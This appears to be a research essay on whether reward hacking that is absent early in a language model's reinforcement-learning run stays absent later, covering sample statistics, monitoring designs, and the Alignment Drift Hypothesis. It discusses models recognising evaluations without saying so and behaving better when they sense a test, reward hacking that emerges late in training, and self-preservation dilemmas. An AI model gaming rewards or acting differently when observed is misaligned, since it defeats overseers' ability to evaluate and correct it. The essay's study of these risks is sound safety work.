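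A model can recognise a test without writing that it has. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model whose training suppressed statements of awareness, but which could still use cues in the prompt to infer that it was being tested about as well as the base model could. Training pressure can also make written reasoning less informative in general. The rise from 2 to 20.6 percent could therefore reflect better recognition of tests or a greater tendency to mention them. The second explanation seems more likely, because the model's ability to tell tests from real use when asked did not improve significantly over the same period.

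Measurements of a model's activations do not depend on what it writes. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an evaluator. They computed a direction from the difference in activations and used it to separate benchmark questions from ordinary conversations. In all six open models, the best layer separated the two with an AUC above 0.7 (chance is 0.5). Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses to an honesty benchmark showed no sign of awareness of being tested. The responses that did mention a test were hardly more likely to come from prompts with test-like activations.

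Heidari and colleagues compared successive stages of Olmo 3's training. The direction in the model's internal representation changed during supervised fine-tuning, then stayed almost identical (a cosine similarity of at least 0.998) through preference training and reasoning training. But in the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of responses with some sign of awareness rose from 3.8 to 6.1 percent in the last stage. The model's reasoning may still have changed despite the stable direction, since the model may have started to use the same information differently. The probe may also respond partly to style, because benchmark questions read differently from ordinary conversations.

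Researchers can test whether a direction matters by adding it to the activations or removing it. In three of the four models that Heidari and colleagues steered, pushing towards evaluation increased mentions of tests. Hobbhahn reports that when Anthropic suppressed features related to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, as one would expect if recognising a test had been restraining it. The same approach gave mixed results on o3 and the late checkpoint from its capabilities run. In some tests, misaligned actions disappeared whether the researchers pushed the model towards "evaluation" or towards "deployment". Schoen and Nitishinskaya conclude that, for this model at least, the difference between evaluation and deployment is probably not the right concept.

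## Whether early stability predicts later stability

Suppose developers inspect 500 rollouts at step 200 and find no reward hacking. They found none at steps 100 and 150 either, and they plan to train the model to step 2,000. To conclude that it will still be honest then, they need four premises:

1. The measurement would have shown a change if there had been one.
2. A flat share means that training exerts no net pressure on it.
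3. The policy has already tried the alternatives that earn more reward.
4. The reward, the data and the reference model will stay the same.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because two tied strategies satisfy all of them and their shares can still change. If the shares move like a random walk, the typical movement grows with the square root of the number of steps. A share that typically moves 2 points in 200 steps would then typically move about 6 points in the next 1,800.

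### How much a clean sample rules out

If hacking made up a share p of rollouts, 500 independent rollouts would contain no hacks with probability (1 − p)^500. At p = 0.6 percent, that probability is 5 percent. So the developers can say with 95 percent confidence only that the share is below about 0.6 percent. (A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of clean rollouts.)

That limit may be too high for a forecast. With the growth equation's earlier settings, a learning rate of 0.5 and a reward gap of 0.2, hacking that starts at 0.6 percent of rollouts reaches half of them in about 880 steps. The developers would need about 1,050 clean rollouts to rule this out by step 2,000, and more if the reward gap is larger.

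Real samples usually contain less information than the same number of independent rollouts, because attempts at the same problem are correlated. If the 500 rollouts come in groups of 16 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they contain about as much information as 200 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.6 percent to 1.5 percent. Missed hacks also raise the limit. Even with 500 independent rollouts, a classifier that catches only 60 percent of hacks raises it from 0.6 percent to 1 percent.

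Detecting a change takes more rollouts than setting a limit. In the growth example, hacking rises from 1.0 to 1.6 percent of rollouts over the first 200 steps. With n rollouts at each checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is √(0.0256/n), so the rise equals two standard errors when n is about 2,850. With that many rollouts, the measured difference will still fall short of two standard errors about half the time. To detect the rise four times out of five, the developers would need about 5,600 rollouts per checkpoint.

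Many evaluations are far smaller. Verma describes one with 36 samples whose ranking changed when he expanded it to 500. At 50 percent accuracy, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 samples and about 2 with 500.

Large training teams may already have enough data to detect rare strategies. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) generated 16 responses to each of 1,000 held-out problems every 100 steps. If those 16,000 responses were independent, a strategy that appeared in none of them would make up less than about 0.02 percent of the model's responses. The team used the responses to measure the pass rate, but a classifier could also sort them by strategy.

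### Why log-odds show a trend earlier

In this invented example, hacking doubles every 100 steps:

| Step | Share | Log-odds | Expected hacks in 2,500 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | −6.9 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.2% | −6.2 | 5 |
| 200 | 0.4% | −5.5 | 10 |
| 300 | 0.8% | −4.8 | 20 |
| 400 | 1.6% | −4.1 | 40 |

The line rises by only 1.5 percentage points in 400 steps on a chart that runs from 0 to 100 percent. In log-odds, it rises steadily by 0.7 every 100 steps, which is equivalent to going from 50 to 67 percent.

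The gain from using log-odds comes from fitting one line to all the checkpoints, since log-odds add no information to any one measurement. At low shares, their standard error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of hacks, or 0.6 for the first row. None of the first three increases in the table would typically reach two standard errors, but the slope of the fitted line would be more than six standard errors above zero. With only 500 rollouts per checkpoint, the slope would still be about three standard errors above zero. A logistic regression on the raw counts fits this line and can handle checkpoints with no hacks, where the log-odds are undefined.

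If the linear trend continued, hacking would reach half of rollouts near step 990. Under the growth equation for plain policy gradients, the log-odds rise at an increasing rate, so hacking would reach that share sooner.

Developers can also estimate how likely a rare strategy is without waiting for it to appear. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took fixed reasoning traces from a base model and computed the probability that each later checkpoint assigned to every token. The same calculation on written examples of hacks could reveal their probability rising from one in a million to one in 100,000. But it would cover only those wordings, and the model might come to hack in other ways.

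In 13 training settings, the log-probabilities of individual tokens changed roughly linearly with the step count, with a typical R² above 0.7. These fits don't rule out acceleration, since even a quantity that grows with the square of the step count has an R² of 0.94 with a straight line. They therefore don't establish that early trends will continue at the same rate.

### Flat shares in a moving policy

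The growth equation shows that a strategy's share can look flat while training pushes it up. Wang and colleagues found that, in one long run, over 70 percent of the weights moved along nearly straight lines, and tokens such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more probable. A policy with flat strategy shares may therefore still be changing.

A strategy's share can also stay flat because training has almost stopped. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned programming models on worked solutions for between 1.0 and 5.8 passes, then trained them with GRPO for 400 steps. By step 200, a Qwen model with collapsed entropy succeeded on only 2 percent of its attempts. At that rate, 85 percent of groups of eight attempts would contain no success (0.98 to the power 8) and give no gradient. Such a policy may hardly change, but easier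 problems could restore the gradient. A learning rate that falls over the run can also keep the share flat.

*How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026), a study of much simpler learners than language models, shows how little a steady measurement can reveal. It modelled decisions by consensus, in which two learners took turns making proposals that the other could support, stand aside from or veto. The learners were tables of estimated values, and one of their rounds is not comparable to a training step.

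For some settings, theory identifies a rule in which each learner lets the other's demanding proposals pass under threat of a veto, and neither could gain by breaking the rule at any point. The learners did not find this rule in any of 300 runs of 100,000 rounds each. When 600 pairs started with it, all of them abandoned it within 300 rounds.

The researchers also compared two settings that differed in how likely the relationship was to continue. They measured how often a proposal passed because the other learner stood aside.

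| Rounds of training | Chance of another round: 5/6 | Chance of another round: 23/24 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 84% | 81–84% |
| 512,000 | About 37% | 81–84% |
| 2 million | About 37% | 81–84% |
| 200 million | Not reported | 79.5% |

After 8,000 rounds the two settings were almost indistinguishable, but only one kept its high rate. Even in that setting, other measures in Van Elteren and Kleshnina's data were still changing. None of its 100 pairs had fully credible rules after 2 million rounds, but 26 did after 200 million. They say these runs do not establish eventual convergence.

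### Alternatives that have not appeared yet

Suppose the developers classify all 512 training rollouts in each of the first 200 steps and find no hacks in 102,400 attempts. The true share of hacks is then probably below 0.003 percent. But the next 1,800 steps contain nine times as many rollouts, so they could include up to 27 hacks. That is not far below the about 35 successful groups that gave even odds of a takeoff in the text game of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues.

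A strategy that is absent from n rollouts may have an expected count of up to 3m/n in the next m. To keep that count below one, the extension can be at most a third as long as the observed run, or about 67 more steps here. This limit does not depend on the batch size, but it assumes that the strategy's probability stays constant.

A strategy missing from a small sample of responses before training can become common afterward. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. They collected 16 responses from each version to each of 240 questions and sorted them by method. After training, 12.7 percent of responses used a method that appeared in none of the original model's 16 responses to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 of the original model's responses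 compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search.

The model may already have had those methods before training. At 95 percent confidence, a method that doesn't appear in 16 samples could still account for up to 17 percent of responses. Cheng and colleagues explain their results as a reweighting of strategies the model already had. On a planning task called BoxNet, the original model solved 34 percent of problems within 1,024 attempts, and the trained model solved 51 percent. A model can therefore fail a problem a thousand times and still solve it after further training.

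### Keeping the conditions the same

Developers can check the fourth premise most easily, because they control the training program. They have to include scheduled changes, such as reference resets.

The competition between strategies can change even when the settings and training data are fixed. The reward gap narrows as the model gets better at honest solving, and repeated passes over the same data may make new strategies possible. For example, a model cannot recall an answer the first time it sees a problem, but it might the tenth time.

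### The best case for extrapolating

Despite these problems, developers can predict some properties of long runs surprisingly well. Khatri and colleagues fitted the pass rate R to the amount of compute C with

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which half the gain has arrived, and B the steepness. They fitted this curve to the first part of a run and continued training to see whether it held. Other researchers have tested similar forecasts:

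| Work | Fitted up to | Tested up to | Predicted quantity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours (7,400 steps) | Pass rate | Close match |
| Khatri and colleagues, mixture of experts | 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 GPU-hours (7,100 steps) | Pass rate | Close match |
| Cheng and colleagues | Step 200 | Step 350 | Benchmark scores | Good in mathematics, unreliable in coding and planning |
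| Wang and colleagues | Step 300 | Various later steps | Model weights | Best accuracy near a target of step 900, worse beyond |

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) predicts a model's later parameters by fitting a straight line to the main direction of their early movement.

The two runs by Khatri and colleagues are the best evidence that a long run can stay predictable. Both lasted over 7,000 steps, and their pass rates followed curves fitted to the earlier parts of the runs. If a strategy with much higher reward had taken over late in either run, the pass rate should have departed from the curve.

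However, the policy could change its method without changing its pass rate, and the curve would still fit. The forecasts also apply to training recipes that the team had selected partly for stability. Some design choices became unstable beyond 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and the team trained a variant for longer only if it had proved stable. A developer with a new recipe doesn't know in advance whether it will stay stable.

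Curves that fit the early part of a run similarly well can also diverge later. Cheng and colleagues fitted two curves to each run, one that levels off and one that keeps rising with the logarithm of compute. The curves were often nearly identical up to step 200. Afterwards, the run on mathematics stayed closer to the rising curve, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off. Shen and colleagues note that most of their own runs covered only the early part of such a curve, before saturation.

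These tests extrapolate to about two to three times the fitted period, measured in compute or steps. Predicting step 2,000 from the first 200 steps means extrapolating to ten times the fitted period, and none of the tests shows that this works, even for accuracy.

Stability at step 200 is a sound basis for inferring stability at step 2,000 in two main cases. In the first, the reward gives hacks no advantage on any problem, so a hack could take over only through chance or a fault in training. In the second, a KL penalty to a fixed reference limits the hack's share at the optimum, and the developers know the reward gaps well enough to calculate that limit. Outside these cases, flat log-odds in a large sample, constant conditions and recovery from a disturbance justify confidence that stability will last modestly beyond the observed run. For strategies that have never appeared, that extension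 is perhaps a third of the run's length.

### Designing a stability test

For a useful test, developers should choose the horizon before the run and state it in rollouts and groups. If they choose it afterwards, they may be tempted to end the test during a quiet period. With 512 rollouts per step in groups of 16, for example, 2,000 steps amount to 1,024,000 rollouts and 64,000 groups. The developers should also record how many groups have mixed scores.

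Several seeds are necessary because discovery depends on chance, but a few seeds provide little information about rare events. If none of five runs shifts, the probability that a run shifts could still be as high as 45 percent. With ten runs the limit is 26 percent, and bringing it below 5 percent takes 59 runs without a shift.

At every checkpoint, the developers sample responses to the same prompts and sort them by strategy. Cheng and colleagues had a language model describe the method in each response and grouped the descriptions by how the response represented the problem and by its key mechanism, ignoring notation and arithmetic. Keeping the raw responses lets developers search earlier checkpoints for a new hack that someone first recognises at, say, step 1,500.

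A gold reward can reveal failures that don't show up in the categories. Verma mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Next, the developers continue the original training on some copies of the settled checkpoint and disturb others, using the earlier test for telling an attractor from a tie. They might train the disturbed copies on hacks until hacking reaches 10 percent of rollouts. Another set gets the same amount of training on honest examples, to show the effect of the interruption itself. The follow-up has to be long enough to show whether hacking falls back. With the growth equation's earlier settings and a disadvantage of 0.2 for hacking, a hacking share pushed to 10 percent would still be above 5 percent after 50 steps.

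Van Elteren and Kleshnina tested how their simple learners responded to a disturbance by restarting each pair in a dispute and comparing it with a copy restarted in normal play. After 2,000 further rounds, the learners' rules for disputes had changed in 28.1 percent of cases, compared with fewer than 0.1 percent of the controls. The rate of agreement by standing aside was 83.5 percent in both groups, so checking only whether that rate recovered would have missed the difference.

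Finally, the developers look for strategies the model has learned but doesn't use. They can ask it to explain or produce hacks, or measure the probability it assigns to written examples of hacks. Beigi and colleagues found that these tests could predict hacking in their setting.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Long run to a fixed horizon | Whether a shift occurs within that horizon | What happens beyond it |
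| Several seeds | How much the outcome depends on chance | Shifts too rare for the number of runs |
| Strategy counts | Changes of method under a flat reward | Strategies the classifier doesn't recognise |
| Gold reward | Loss of real performance | Changes between equally good methods |
| Continued copies | Whether the settled policy moves in a consistent direction | Whether other runs would settle in the same place |
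| Disturbance | Whether the policy recovers from a change of that size and kind | Larger changes and other rival strategies |
| Probes for unused strategies | What the model can do or explain | Whether it will start doing it |

The disturbance test is also harsher than natural discovery in one respect, because training on good examples of hacks may teach the model to carry them out better than it would have learned to by itself. If the model recovers, that is therefore fairly strong evidence of local stability, but a failure to recover may overstate the danger.

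### The bias from reporting the best checkpoint

Papers often report the checkpoint with the highest score, which makes training look better and more stable than it was. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50 percent at each of 20 checkpoints, and the developers test each checkpoint on 500 fresh questions. The standard error is 2.2 points, and the highest of the 20 scores will average about 54 percent. The model will then seem to have declined after its peak, or to have needed a precise amount of training, although its true accuracy never changed.

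Testing the chosen checkpoint on new questions removes this error, but the report still omits the other checkpoints. A paper that reported only the best checkpoint from the main run by Beigi and colleagues would describe a capable programming model without mentioning that the same run later produced a reward hacker. If many papers report only their best checkpoint, late shifts will rarely appear in the literature even if they are common.

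Selective reporting of runs adds to the problem. Verma describes the published record as the small fraction of runs that worked. Teams can remedy this by publishing the whole curve for every seed, including the final checkpoint and any abandoned runs.

A checkpoint's best score is also a poor guide to how it will respond to more training. Aphale and Liu found that longer supervised training raised the Qwen model's initial score but lowered the peak it could reach with reinforcement learning. With longer supervised training, the peak share of problems solved within ten attempts was 48 percent instead of 81 percent, and it came at step 50 instead of step 250. The evaluation used only 40 problems, and a larger DeepSeek model did not show this reversal.

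### Stopping, rolling back or continuing

A developer whose model behaves well at step 200 can stop training there. This protects against future shifts because the weights no longer change. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal note in an Alignment Forum essay that researchers already limit reinforcement learning to keep models from exploiting a flawed reward model. Stopping doesn't remove hacks that are already present at a low rate, and it gives up any improvement from further training.

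Stopping a run at an early warning sign can save compute. Aphale and Liu propose ending a 400-step run at step 150 if entropy has fallen by more than half since step 10, which saves 62.5 percent of the training steps. But this rule comes from a few related runs. Verma stopped one run at step 81, after its validation accuracy fell from 0.653 to 0.652, and describes the decision as premature. In another of his runs, a measure of the model's internal activations changed sign at step 125 while accuracy stayed high. He interprets this as consolidation, although it might have looked like a reason to stop.

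Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint makes sense once something has gone wrong, because it undoes everything the model learned after that point, whereas bad behaviour that has been trained away can return quickly. But the earlier checkpoint faces the same reward and may already contain the rare strategy, so unless the training changes, a rollback mostly delays the same problem. The developers also have to go back far enough. Aphale and Liu could not restore a collapsed model with entropy regularisation or label smoothing during reinforcement learning, and conclude that the fix has to come before that stage.

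Continuing to train under monitoring is reasonable if the developers can check at intervals shorter than a takeover. In the two self-praise runs described earlier, hacking went from the loosest threshold to the strictest in 6 and 14 steps, so a check every 100 steps could miss the whole transition. Checking every five steps need not take much extra compute, because the training rollouts already exist. At 512 rollouts per step, each check would have 2,560 to classify, although the policy and the problems change slightly from step to step.

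Frequent checks also produce false alarms. There would be 360 checks from step 200 to step 2,000, and a 5 percent false-alarm rate would mean about 18 alarms with no real change. The developers can require two alarms in a row and then take a larger sample. They also need to save checkpoints often so they can roll back to a point before the rise began.

If the model already does its job well, the likely gain from ten times more training may not justify the risk, and it is better to stop. If the gain matters, it is better to continue with monitoring than to rely on the first 200 steps, provided that someone has the authority to halt the run when an alarm is confirmed. Wang and colleagues found something loosely similar when they forecast model weights. Long forecasts degraded, but alternating 20 steps of real training with 100 steps of extrapolation worked well because the real training corrected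 the accumulated error.

### Does repeated modification make misalignment more likely?

Clymer and colleagues consider a broader worry, which they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if developers select for alignment, as long as their measures of it are fixed and unreliable. "Drift" here means a change in the system's values, and the modifications include new memories as well as training.

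The argument has two parts. First, there may be far more ways to merely look aligned than to be aligned, so random changes tend to lead away from alignment. Second, developers correct only the misalignment they detect, so whatever they miss accumulates.

Repeated modification makes hidden misalignment nearly certain only if later modifications are unlikely to reverse it. Suppose each modification has a 1 percent chance of making an aligned system undetectably misaligned. If no later modification reverses this, the chance of misalignment after 100 modifications is 63 percent. If each modification also has a 9 percent chance of restoring alignment to a misaligned system, the chance of misalignment levels off at 10 percent.

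Clymer and colleagues themselves point out that misalignment that passes every check is also a very specific condition, so random changes might disrupt it just as they disrupt alignment. The counting argument would give a reason to treat the two cases differently, but Clymer and colleagues know of no experiment that has tested it.

Their simulations also give mixed support. In one, 10,000 agents differ in how readily they become misaligned and how easily developers detect it. Selection removes the agents that change quickly, so the share of aligned agents falls with the logarithm of the number of selection rounds. It therefore falls only as much between 200 and 2,000 rounds as between 20 and 200. With a different starting mix of agents, misalignment builds up much faster.

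The other simulation trains a four-parameter model against a detector of misalignment. Each correction makes the model more aligned but also makes the detector slightly less reliable, and alignment eventually collapses. When the simulation included a penalty for distorting the detector, the model stayed aligned. It is unknown whether real models face such a penalty, but they might if the detector relies on representations that the model also needs for its work.

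In a small experiment, Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned two language models and tested them on dilemmas between obeying the law and preserving themselves. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model changed little. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, which the hypothesis does not predict. They also point out that DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no training for honesty or harmlessness, yet its reasoning appears mostly benign. They guess that the hypothesis will prove either false or unproblematic in practice, although they think the hypothesis could fit more capable systems better.

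A reader who replied to the essay doubts that damaging a model's fine-tuning would give it coherent bad goals, and expects the model to revert towards its base behaviour. The reader also argues that if reinforcement learning on task completion produces a misaligned system, the reward is the cause and "drift" is the wrong word. The distinction affects the remedy, because a developer can reduce random change by modifying the model less often, but a flawed reward will keep pushing the model in the same direction until someone corrects the reward.
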